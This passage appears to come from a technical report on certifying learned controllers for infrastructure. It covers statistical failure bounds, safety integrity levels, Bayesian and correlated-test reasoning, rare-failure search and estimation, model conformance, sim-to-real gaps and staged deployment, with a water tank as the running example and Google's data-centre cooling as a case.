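Some methods can still give a valid bound. *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* (Kong, Donovan and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a simulated spacecraft landing with uncertain gravity. The team designed it with covariance steering, which uses a simplified model to plan both the average path and the spread around it. They then ran the controller in a detailed simulator, moved the run with the most violations into a special set and tightened the limits in the simplified model. They repeated this until every run outside the set had no violations.

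The bound depends on how many runs are needed to determine the final controller. If a few are enough, the others serve almost as new tests of it, but the bound is looser than new tests would give because the method chose which runs to set aside. With 600 runs, Kong and colleagues certified with 99.9% confidence that at most 4.9% of runs violate the specification.

Six hundred new runs without a violation would have supported a bound of 1.1% at the same confidence. The gap has two causes. Reuse raises the bound even if no run enters the set, in which case the formula of Kong and colleagues gives 1.5%. Each run that does enter the set raises the bound further, to almost 5% at 11 runs. If a test of 600 new runs had contained 11 violations, the Clopper–Pearson bound would have been 4.2%.

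However, this controller failed in 3.1% of 1,000 validation runs, so 600 new runs would have had about 19 violations and given a bound of about 6%. For this controller, reusing the runs therefore gave a bound no looser than a fresh test of the same size would have. The method also improved the design, since the original controller was meant to have a 5% risk but failed in 9.6% of the validation runs.

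The stated confidence is slightly too high. Kong and colleagues added runs in batches of 100 and stopped when the bound first fell below 5%, after the sixth batch. Stopping at the first acceptable bound is a choice based on the data, so it requires a correction. They say it does not, although they say that picking the best of several bounds does. Each of the six bounds can be wrong with probability 0.1%, so the guaranteed confidence is only 99.4% rather than 99.9%. Kong and colleagues do require engineers to fix the method's settings, such as how much to tighten the limits after a violation, before drawing the certification runs.

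### How long a test do safety targets need?

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which level 4 is the strictest. The target for a system that acts only in an emergency, such as a shut-off valve, is a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when needed. The target for a system that acts continuously, such as a tank controller, is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the standard's figures for how much failure-free experience would support each level.

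| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean demands, 95% confidence | Clean demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 460,000 |

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours, 95% confidence | Clean hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
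| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 460 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Daniels and Tudor give 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. This must be a misprint for 4.6 × 10⁶, since a higher confidence level can't require fewer hours.

The numbers are again 3 divided by the target, or 4.6 divided by the target at 99% confidence, where the target is the strict end of each range. A system that only has to fall within the SIL 2 range for demands, below 10⁻², therefore needs about 300 demands without a failure rather than 3,000. The tables come from an informative (non-binding) annex that applies to existing software, and failure-free hours alone are not enough to qualify a controller for a SIL.

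Showing that a controller has at most one dangerous failure per million hours takes about 3 million hours without one, or 342 years on one plant. In a simulator, those hours can be run as 125,000 independent days. If each day takes a second to compute, one processor finishes in a day and a half. For the strict end of SIL 4, which is one dangerous failure per billion hours, the same processor would need four years.

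Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the classic argument that testing cannot verify the strictest reliability targets. Their example was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is typical of aircraft. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours, so observing one failure would take 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

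They also asked whether engineers could test for less time and extrapolate from how failures become rarer as faults are fixed. For one program, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The same problem arises when engineers keep retraining a learned controller until its failure rate looks low enough.

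Butler and Finelli allow one exception that matters for infrastructure, for systems that receive inputs slowly. If a system receives one input an hour and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 32 years, and many computers could share the work. They consider such systems outside their subject, because flight controls take ten or more inputs per second, and they warn that slower systems usually do more computing for each input. A tank controller decides only once an hour, so the exception could apply to it. But the calculation treats each input as an independent trial, so for the tank each trial would have to be a whole day. The exception doesn't apply to a voltage controller that acts many times a second.

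Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a related conclusion the same year. They showed how much failure-free operation each claim needs, and argued that even testing, good practice and redundant design together would often fall orders of magnitude short of the strictest requirements. Later writers credited them with a fixed limit, often a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they "did not say anything like this". The claims a test can support depend on the system, the budget and what engineers already know about similar systems, and they call a single limit for all systems absurd.

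Computing is now cheap enough to simulate millions of runs, so the main doubt is whether the test software and the rule that defines a failure are correct. For example, a rule that checks the tank's level only on the hour misses any dip in between, however many runs the project computes. For very rare failures, projects can also search for dangerous conditions directly instead of waiting for them to occur by chance.

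### What prior evidence adds

The 3/n bound leaves out what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of q, and updating it with the results. It can then give a 95% probability that q is below the target, which is what many people want "95% confidence" to mean.

The difficulty is choosing the prior. With few or no failures in the data, its shape strongly affects the answer, and engineers rarely have grounds for a complete distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for the parts they can justify. Suppose they have confidence θ that q is at most ε, a strict design goal. Of all the distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the one least favourable to the claim. To show that q is at most p, with p larger than ε, after n clean runs, the worst case puts probability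 θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues then gives

P(q ≤ p) ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The table applies this to the tank. The claim is that, with 95% probability, violations occur in at most 0.1% of runs. The design goal is 0.01%.

| Confidence in the design goal before testing | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
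| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

The ordinary test needs 2,995 runs without a violation to reach 95% confidence, which is different from a 95% Bayesian probability. Strong prior evidence can therefore make most of these runs unnecessary, but with weak evidence the Bayesian claim needs more runs than the ordinary one. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on verified safety subsystems, the record of similar systems and earlier simulations. A project must not count the same runs in both the prior and the test results.

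A prior chosen for convenience can make a test seem like much stronger evidence than it is. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how many failure-free demands are needed for a probability of about 99% that the next 46 demands will all succeed. If every failure probability is considered equally likely before the test, 4,602 are needed. The paper then keeps only the total probability that this prior assigns to each of three ranges (below 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴) and assumes the least favourable distribution within each range. The requirement rises to 46,861. This tenfold difference comes entirely from untested assumptions about the shape of the prior. If one failure occurs during the test, the required totals are 9,229 and 52,320 demands.

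### When more clean runs lower confidence

All these calculations assume independent runs, and an assessor may not be certain that they are. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include that doubt in the calculation. They add a number λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of n clean tests is then

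(1 − q) · [1 − (1 − λ)q/(1 − q)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals q, the tests are independent and this probability becomes (1 − q)ⁿ. If λ is 1, either every test fails or none does, so the probability is 1 − q for any n, and any number of clean tests provides no more evidence than one. For λ between q and 1, n tests provide roughly as much evidence as (1 − λ)n independent ones when q is small. With λ = 0.9, 2,995 clean tests support an upper bound on q of about 1% instead of 0.1%.

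In another paper, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, report that continued success can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. A simplified example shows how. Before testing, an assessor considers three possibilities for the tank:

- With probability 90%, the controller is good and violates a limit in 0.01% of runs.
- With probability 9%, it is bad, violates a limit in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent.
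- With probability 1%, it is equally bad, but its failures are perfectly clustered, so that a test shows either all of them or none.

| Clean runs | Probability that the controller is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 600 | 98.8% |
| 3,000 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 97.1% |
| 30,000 | 82% |
| 50,000 | 38% |

The first few hundred clean runs raise confidence in the controller because they nearly rule out the bad controller with independent runs. Further clean runs are evidence against the good controller, which should have had about three violations in 30,000 runs and five in 50,000. The bad controller with clustered failures would produce a clean record of any length, and so would a test program that wrongly marks every run as clean.

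If the assessor were certain that the runs were independent, more clean runs would always help, as Salako and Muhammad confirm for their own model. The decline also depends on the assumption that even the good controller sometimes fails. If the assessor moves 10 of the 90 percentage points to the possibility that the controller cannot fail, confidence after a very long clean test settles at about 91% instead of falling towards zero. More runs will not raise it, because a perfect controller and a test that cannot reveal failures would both produce only clean runs.

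## How can failures too rare for ordinary testing be found and measured?

Random testing produces a one-in-a-million failure only about once in every million runs. Engineers who cannot simulate that many runs have to steer the simulator towards failures, and the right method depends on what they want to know. One failing run disproves a claim that a controller never fails, but it does not show how often the controller fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore separates falsification, which looks for a failure, from failure probability estimation. The methods it covers need only the simulator's inputs and outputs, so they also work for networks too large to verify.

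### Searching for one failure

Falsification treats the hunt for a failure as an optimisation problem. The engineer scores each run by how close it came to breaking a limit. For the tank, the score is the smallest margin during the day:

m(d) = the minimum, over all hours t, of h(t) − 1 and 5 − h(t),

where d is the sequence of 24 demands. A negative margin means that the run broke a limit. An optimiser looks for the sequence with the smallest margin, using only demands that the claim permits.

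The crude controller always pumps 0.3 m an hour, so if demand is also 0.3 m in every hour, the level stays at 3 m and the margin is 2 m. From there, each new run raises demand to 0.5 m in one more hour, starting with the first, and the margin falls by 0.2 m. The twelfth run has eleven high-demand hours and fails with a margin of −0.2 m. Random testing under the simple scenario distribution would need at least 250 runs on average to find a failure, since at most 0.4% of runs break a limit. The search depends on the margin because a pass-or-fail score would have been the same for the first eleven runs.

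With a learned controller, the margin can shrink and grow again as the demands change. The optimiser may then stop at a sequence that no small change makes worse, even though a very different sequence would cause a failure. Slow simulators make the search harder. *DreamTest* (2026) fits a world model, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold, to the log of a controller's training. It then uses the model's predictions to estimate which test conditions will end in failure. A predicted failure must be reproduced in the original simulator before it can refute a claim that the controller is safe.

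The run with the smallest margin may be so extreme that it is unlikely to occur. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely failure. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) explains that the method uses reinforcement learning. A second learner controls the disturbances, and its reward favours failures that are likely under the probability model.

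Suppose the tank's hourly demands follow a bell curve centred on 0.3 m, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m and cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.5 m. The crude controller fails if demand is 0.5 m for eleven hours and 0.3 m for the rest of the day. It also fails if demand is 0.384 m in all 24 hours, which is several hundred thousand times as likely because likelihood drops steeply with the square of each hour's excess over 0.3 m. Moderately hot days are therefore a greater concern for the operator than afternoons of extreme heat.

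### Why an unsuccessful search is not a proof

An optimiser may find no failure because none exists or because it tried the wrong inputs, and it can be hard to tell which. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) gives the example of a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network (a network with memory). The condenser was simulated for 35 seconds while the steam flow varied between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds. The paper compared random sampling and simulated annealing, a standard optimiser, with versions that also used gradient descent. The gradients came from linear approximations of the model, so the gradient-based versions need more information about the system than its inputs and outputs.

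| Search method | Trials that found a failure | Average simulations per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Random sampling with gradient descent | 50 of 50 | 87 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient descent | 50 of 50 | 62 |

Someone who saw only the first two rows might have concluded that the controller was safe. Gradient descent alone also found no failures from three different starting inputs, with the margin stuck at 0.0002 to 0.0003. The combined methods found small failures, with pressures about 0.002 outside the band, but these still disprove the claim that the pressure always stays within it.

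The condenser is still a benchmark in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for testing and verification tools. In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), each method had ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations. Neither random testing nor any search tool with reported results found a failure in the condenser. The failing inputs from 2018 may lie outside the sets that these tools searched. One version of the task allows only steam flows made of 20 constant segments, whereas Yaghoubi and Fainekos let the flow take any shape.

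One of the tools, Part-X, also estimates what share of the possible inputs leads to a failure. For the condenser, its upper bounds at 95% confidence were 0.0027% with the constant segments and exactly zero with smoother inputs. The same results give reason to doubt that a bound of zero rules out failures. On one requirement for a car's automatic transmission, Part-X found a failure in all ten trials, after 67 simulations on average, and still gave an upper bound of zero. Random testing needed 74 simulations on average to find a failure, which suggests that roughly 1% of the inputs fail. Khandait and colleagues publish these bounds without an in-depth analysis.

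Search does not always beat random testing either. In one of the competition's problems, a neural network must keep a levitating magnet close to a changing target. With one tolerance and a fixed input format, random testing found a failure in four of ten trials. A tool that uses a language model to propose inputs found one in all ten, after 170 simulations on average, and another tool succeeded in five. Two other tools did worse than random testing. One succeeded in a single trial and the other in none, although the one that never succeeded had to divide its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for that model.

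Comparisons of search tools may also leave out the cases where search fails. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) excluded the condenser benchmark because at most one algorithm in the 2023 competition had found a failure in it, and excluded other benchmarks because they were too easy. These exclusions are sensible for comparing tools, but success rates on the remaining benchmarks give little indication of how often a search misses a failure.

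A project also cannot use the number of unsuccessful search runs as n in the 3/n formula from the previous section. The formula requires independent runs, and an optimiser bases each run on the earlier ones.

### Checking every item on a list

If the claim covers a finite list of conditions, a project can simulate all of them. Grid engineers do this when they remove each line in turn and check that the rest of the grid stays within its limits. The 118-bus test grid has 186 lines, so testing every single-line outage from 50 fixed starting states takes 9,300 runs. If the simulator and the controller are both deterministic, each run has only one possible outcome, so passing all 9,300 proves, without a confidence level, that none of these outages breaks a limit from those starting states in that simulator. The same number of random runs without a failure would show only that the failure probability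 is at most 0.03%, but that result would apply to the whole scenario distribution.

The proof does not cover outages from starting states outside the 50, or two lines failing together. Testing every pair of lines from each of the 50 states would take 860,250 runs, and testing every group of three would take almost 53 million.

A recorded or simulated year also gives a finite list of operating points. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) simulated a year on a real German grid layout in 15-minute steps, which gave 35,040 points. They kept 20% for testing a learned controller that reduces solar output and flexible demand. With an accurate grid model, the controller removed 98.9% of the total violation. Even 100% would have proven only that it removes violations at the test points. They also excluded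 all points with voltages below 0.8 or above 1.2 per unit, because protection systems would normally handle these, so results for the list would not cover the most extreme conditions.

The number of possible demand sequences quickly becomes too large to test them all. If the tank's demand could take only five values each hour, there would be 5²⁴ possible days, or about 60 million billion. Checking them all at a million runs per second would take about 1,900 years and would still miss demands between the five values.

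A worst-case argument can sometimes replace most of the runs. The crude controller ignores the level, so higher demand in any hour always leads to a lower level afterwards. Two runs from 3 m, one with maximum demand throughout and one with minimum, therefore give the lowest and highest levels that any permitted sequence can produce. After ten hours these are exactly 1 and 5 m, which proves that the crude controller respects the limits for ten hours. This argument is not generally valid for a learned controller, which might respond to an hour of low demand by switching the pump off just before demand rises.

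### Measuring a one-in-a-million risk

If a share p of all runs fails, the share of failures in n ordinary runs has a relative error of

√((1 − p)/(p·n)),

where relative error means the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p. For p = 10⁻⁶ and an error of 10%, n is about 100 million. A test of that size contains about 100 failures.

Importance sampling makes the failures more common and then corrects for having done so. The runs come from a new distribution q instead of the scenario distribution p. In the notation of Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a set of NASA slides, the estimate is

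μ = (1/n) Σ f(x)·p(x)/q(x), summed over the n runs,

where f(x) is 1 if run x fails and 0 if it does not. The ratio p(x)/q(x) reduces the weight of runs that q makes too common.

The tank's two-neuron controller provably copes with any permitted demand if the pump works. Suppose that a heatwave keeps demand at 0.5 m an hour all day on one day in 1,000, and that a fault limits the pump to 0.4 m an hour equally often and independently. Starting from 3 m, the tank falls below its limit if both happen on the same day, and practically never if only one does. The daily failure probability is therefore one in a million.

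Now let the simulator produce heatwaves and pump faults on half of all days each. A quarter of the runs then fail, and each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or four in a million. If 75 of 300 runs fail, the estimate is

(75/300) × 0.000004 = 0.000001.

With n runs, the relative error is √(3/n), so 300 runs are enough for 10%. So few are needed because the engineer already knew what causes the failures and chose q accordingly.

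Multilevel splitting needs less knowledge of the cause. It reaches the rare event through a series of more common ones, such as ever smaller margins to the limit. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a widely used form called subset simulation. For a failure probability of one in a million, the stages could work like this:

1. Simulate ordinary runs and keep the 10% with the smallest margins.
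2. Generate new runs whose margins are all at least as small as those, usually by making small changes to the runs that were kept.
3. Again keep the 10% with the smallest margins, and repeat until the last threshold is the limit itself.

The failure probability is the product of the shares from all stages, here 0.1⁶. With n runs per stage, each stage adds (1 − 0.1)/(0.1·n) = 9/n to the squared relative error, so six stages add 54/n. For a relative error of 10%, 54/n = 0.1², which gives n = 5,400, or 32,400 runs in all, about 3,000 times fewer than with ordinary testing.

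The calculation assumes that the runs within each stage are independent, that errors in one stage do not affect the next, and that every stage has a probability of exactly 0.1. In practice, the runs are not fully independent because many of the new ones are variations of the same few old ones. If 5,400 related runs contain only as much information as 1,800 independent ones, the true error is 17%, but the formula still gives 10%.

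### The failures that the estimate leaves out

Both methods can give a precise probability for the wrong set of failures. Suppose the tank's level sensor also sticks at 3.5 m for a whole day, once in 100,000 days. The two-neuron controller then never starts the pump, and the tank falls below 1 m under any permitted demand, which raises the true failure probability to eleven in a million.

If the importance sampler still produces stuck sensors at their natural rate, 300 runs have a 99.7% chance of containing none. The estimate will then be about one in a million, with a calculated error of 10%, although the true value is eleven times as high. The estimator is still unbiased, because the rare test that includes a stuck sensor on an ordinary day would give an estimate of more than 1%, which is far too high, but this doesn't help a project that runs the test only once. If q leaves out stuck sensors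 altogether, no number of runs will correct the estimate.

Splitting has a similar weakness. There is a 95% chance that the first 5,400 runs contain no stuck sensor. The runs with the smallest margins will then mostly be days of high demand, and small changes to those demands produce more such days but never a stuck sensor. A sensor that works perfectly until it sticks also causes no near misses, so the stages give no warning of it.

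Lehna and Hassouna (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, found five distinct clusters among the failures of learned grid controllers that reroute power. Starting from a known failure does not solve the problem of finding the other kinds. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that searches tend to converge on a single failure. An importance sampler built around that failure would also miss the others.

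Ordinary runs provide a check because they do not depend on assumptions about where the failures are. About 300,000 runs would have a 95% chance of including a stuck sensor, if the simulator can produce one. If none failed, they would support an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the total failure probability across the scenario distribution. The lower figure of one in a million would still depend on the sampler having covered every important way to fail.

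## What more is needed before a simulator result supports a claim about the real plant?

Besides proofs and clean test runs, a claim about the real plant needs evidence of how the plant differs from its model. The proofs for the tank assume that the town never uses more than 0.5 m of water in an hour. If the utility's records show even one hour at 0.55 m, none of those proofs covers that day. Clean test runs don't show what the controller does at 0.55 m either if the simulator never produces a demand above 0.5 m.

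### What plant records can refute

The effect of an hour with 0.55 m of demand depends on the controller. The two-neuron controller pumps 0.6 m whenever the level is below 2.7 m, so an engineer can redo its proof for any demand up to 0.6 m. The safety filter needs correcting because it accepts a pump setting of 0.3 m at a level of 1.2 m, and a demand of 0.55 m then lowers the tank to 0.95 m. With the slow pump, the lowest safe level for a stopped pump rises from 2.0 to 2.25 m. Even after these corrections, nobody knows whether 0.55 m is the maximum demand.

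In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2024) give the exact condition, called reachset conformance, under which safety carries over from a model to a plant. The model's reachable outputs must include every output the plant can reach, at every time step and for every planned starting state and sequence of inputs.

In the model, a tank level of 2 m and a pump setting of 0.3 m lead to a next level between 1.8 and 2.2 m. A reading of 1.75 m therefore refutes the model if the sensor is accurate. If each reading can be off by 3 cm, the true demand may have been only 0.49 m, and the reading is consistent with a model that includes this sensor error.

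Lützow and Althoff point out that engineers can check conformance only for the samples they have, so one measurement can refute it but more measurements can't prove it. Searching for a mismatch can be faster than waiting for one. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) describes a search that gives a model and its implementation the same inputs and starting conditions, and looks for the ones that make their outputs differ most. Engineers can't try arbitrary inputs on a working water system, though, so they mostly depend on whatever the records contain.

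When a record contradicts a model, engineers can enlarge the model's uncertainty. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) keeps the original equations and computes the smallest uncertainty sets that account for every measured run. More uncertainty makes safety harder to prove. If the records raised the tank's demand bound above 0.6 m, the pump could no longer keep up with demand and no invariant set would exist.

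Reachset conformance is enough for limits that apply at each hour separately. A claim such as "the level never spends more than three hours in a row below 2 m" depends on the order of the hours, so it needs the stricter trace conformance, which requires the model to reproduce each measured sequence as a whole.

### How far records can support a model

Records can still limit how often the plant leaves its model. Suppose the utility models hourly demand as 0.3 m plus or minus a, and makes a just large enough to cover n recorded days. For a model with d adjustable numbers of this kind, Lützow and colleagues show that at least a share 1 − ε of new runs will fit the model, with a confidence of at least

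1 − Σ C(n, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

The tank has one adjustable number, so this reduces to 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the formula for clean test runs. With 600 recorded days, the utility can say with 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of future days will fit the model. Even with ten years of records, it cannot rule out a day outside the model about once every three years. Models with more adjustable numbers need more data. For a simulated pendulum with five such numbers, 500 runs are enough to show, with more than 99.9999% confidence, that 95% of new runs fit. Raising the share to 98% takes about 1,160 runs.

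A hard guarantee about the model thus becomes a statistical claim about the plant. If a controller provably respects the limits for every demand in the model, it can break them only on days when demand falls outside the model. After 600 days of records, that means at most 0.5% of days.

Like the bound from clean test runs, this bound assumes that the days are independent and come from the distribution the controller will face. Real water demand is similar from one day to the next, so the days are not independent, and the distribution changes when the town builds a new housing estate.

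The old controller also influenced what the records contain. If it kept the tank near 3 m, the records do not show how well the pump works against the higher pressure of a nearly full tank, and a new controller might let the tank get that full.

### Adding the simulator's error to a test bound

For a statistical claim, the simplest correction uses the total variation distance between simulated and real runs. An event is anything that either happens in a run or does not. The distance D is the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability in the plant and its probability in the simulator. Breaking a limit is one such event, so

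P_plant(violation) ≤ P_simulator(violation) + D.

If 2,995 clean runs support a bound of 0.1% in the simulator and the distance D is 1%, the bound for the plant is 1.1%. Ten times as many runs would only reduce it to 1.01%. To claim 0.1% for the plant, the project needs D to be below 0.1%, however many simulations it runs.

Total variation is a strict measure because it counts differences that have nothing to do with safety. If the simulator reports water levels to the millimetre and the plant's sensor reports whole centimetres, almost every simulated run contains a reading that the plant cannot produce. D is then close to 100% even if the water behaves identically in both.

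Vincent and colleagues use a narrower measure, a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. It compares the distribution of one score, such as how low the level fell, and counts only shifts towards worse scores. If this distance is at most α, the probability that a run fails in the plant exceeds the probability in the simulator by at most α. The corrected bound is therefore the Clopper–Pearson bound plus α.

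A bound on the lowest level must instead hold in a larger share of simulated runs. To show that the real tank stays above 1.3 m on 99% of days when α is 0.5%, the simulated tank must do so in 99.5% of runs. Showing this takes 598 runs instead of 299. If α is 1%, the required share is 100%, which no number of runs can establish.

Ignoring the shift between simulator and plant makes the stated confidence too high. Suppose a controller breaks a limit in 0.5% of simulated runs but on 1.5% of real days. A test of 299 simulated runs has a 22% chance of showing no violations, in which case the project would report with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. That bound is false for the real plant, so the project would report a wrong bound 22% of the time instead of at most 5%.

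Vincent and colleagues tested their correction on a simulated walking robot. Their stand-in for the real robot was the same simulator with a different amount of noise in the starting state. The corrected bounds held at the intended confidence level whenever the shift was within the stated α. In a real project, someone has to supply α, which Vincent and colleagues acknowledge may be hard.

For pass-or-fail runs, α limits how much more often the plant fails than the simulator, so measuring α directly requires the plant's failure rate, which is what the simulator was supposed to help bound. A utility that watched the real tank for 299 independent days without a violation could claim a 1% bound on the daily violation rate without using the simulator.

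Engineers can sometimes avoid this by examining the simulator one part at a time. If the tank's equation is exact and only the demand distribution is wrong, simulated and real runs differ by no more than the daily demand sequences do. If demands are also independent from hour to hour, the daily distance is at most 24 times the hourly one. For example, if the simulator leaves out the fire brigade, which draws extra water in one hour out of 2,000, the hourly distance is 0.05% and the daily distance is at most 1.2%. Such hours occur about four times a year, so engineers should find the omission in a few years of records, but a rarer event could go unnoticed for decades.

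### Simulation-gap functions

Instead of one distance for whole runs, engineers can measure how far a model is off at each state and action. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, do this for a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random effects. For each component i of the state, they look for a function γᵢ with

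|average next state in the simulator − next state in the model| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

for every state x and action u. The controller's designer can then treat the gap as a disturbance of at most γᵢ and use the simple model.

To find γ, they run every action many times in the simulator from each state on a grid. They fit γ to the average differences and add margins for sampling error and for the states between grid points. The method needs a finite list of actions, a bound on the simulator's randomness, and a limit on how quickly its behaviour changes between states. In their experiments, they estimated the bound and the limit from data.

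For the tank, simulating each combination of 40 levels and seven pump settings 1,000 times would take 280,000 simulated hours. The amount of simulation needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a small wheeled robot with three state variables, the stated grid spacing would require more than 2 trillion simulator steps. Sangeerth and colleagues report that data collection took 8.7 hours, so they probably used far fewer steps.

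In the robot experiment, a controller built with an earlier method that ignored randomness hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. All the runs started from the same position, so its result supports a collision probability of at most 0.3% from that position in that simulator.

The formal guarantee covers only the average next state, so it is much weaker than zero collisions suggests. Under the simple scenario distribution, the crude tank controller keeps the average level at exactly 3 m, yet on some days the level still goes outside its limits. Sangeerth and colleagues say their guarantee concerns the expected trajectory, and they plan to extend it to individual trajectories.

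The paper reports a confidence of 95.95%, but its formulas give about 57% with the stated variance bounds, error margins and 1,000 repetitions. The printed gap is also implausible, at 0.11 m per step for a robot that can move at most 0.01 m per step. No controller could steer around obstacles with disturbances that large. The code may use different values from those printed.

Despite their paper's title, Sangeerth and colleagues compare a model with a simulator and use no physical robot in their experiments. They assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work.

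### Moving from the simulator to the plant in stages

Calculation alone cannot show that a simulator result holds for the real plant, so projects also need evidence from the plant, which can be dangerous to collect. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulator benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes a sequence of steps, each testing something the earlier ones did not. The controller first trains in a simulator, where engineers also develop its safety checks. It then runs with real hardware, monitors a live data centre without controlling it, and finally controls a non-critical part of the data centre under supervision. The paper does not report a deployment that followed these steps.

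Before any of this, a project can replay plant records. For the tank, the utility can test the new controller on last year's hourly demands, since the town's demand hardly depends on the pump. It still has to calculate the tank levels from the tank equation, because the recorded levels resulted from the old controller's pumping. Replay therefore tests the demand assumptions but not the equation.

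The results of a replay also depend on which of the controller's proposals the engineers consider realistic. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) calculated how much energy different settings would have saved during 2023. The total fell from 126.8 MWh to 82.1 MWh with a cap on the savings, and to 13.4 MWh when only actions that passed a further review counted.

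Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real control computer to a simulated plant. It can reveal rounding errors, late commands and solver timeouts, which a proof about the network's formula does not cover. Because the plant is still simulated, the test does not check whether the model gets the plant's physics right.

In shadow mode, the controller receives live measurements and calculates commands, but the existing system still runs the plant. Operators can see how the controller responds to noisy or missing readings and how often the safety filter would have changed its commands, but not how the plant would have responded to them. If the new controller would let the tank fall to 1.5 m while waiting for cheap electricity, but the old one keeps it near 3 m, months of shadow operation will never test the new controller at 1.5 m. In advisory operation, people decide whether to carry out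 each recommendation, so the plant responds to some of the controller's choices, but probably not to the riskiest ones.

The next step is to give the controller limited authority. For the tank with the slow pump, the utility could let the network choose the setting only when the level is between 2.5 and 3.5 m, and hand control to a proven backup controller otherwise. In the worst case at the low end, the network stops the pump at 2.5 m and demand lowers the level by 0.5 m to 2.0 m, the lowest safe level for a stopped pump. In the worst case at the high end, the level rises from 3.5 to 4.0 m with the pump at full rate, which is also just safe. Within that range, the network can therefore choose any setting the pump can reach without endangering the tank, as long as the model conforms.

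Clean days on the plant count like clean runs, but they accumulate slowly. If the days are independent, 90 clean days give a bound of 3.3%, and a full clean year gives 0.8%. These bounds apply only to the controller under its current restrictions, so the count restarts when the utility widens the band.

### Google's data-centre cooling

The best-known deployment of this kind went through an advisory stage. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that DeepMind and Google developed in 2016 to recommend cooling settings to operators. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the recommendations reduced the energy used for cooling by around 40%. In August 2018, Google announced that the system was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres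 under operators' supervision.

Cooling Post reports that Google's cooling system collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions will affect energy use, and the system picks the one that should use the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen actions before carrying them out. MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool* adds that other networks predict temperature and pressure for the next hour, to keep the data centre within its operating limits. ITOps Times reports eight safety mechanisms in all.

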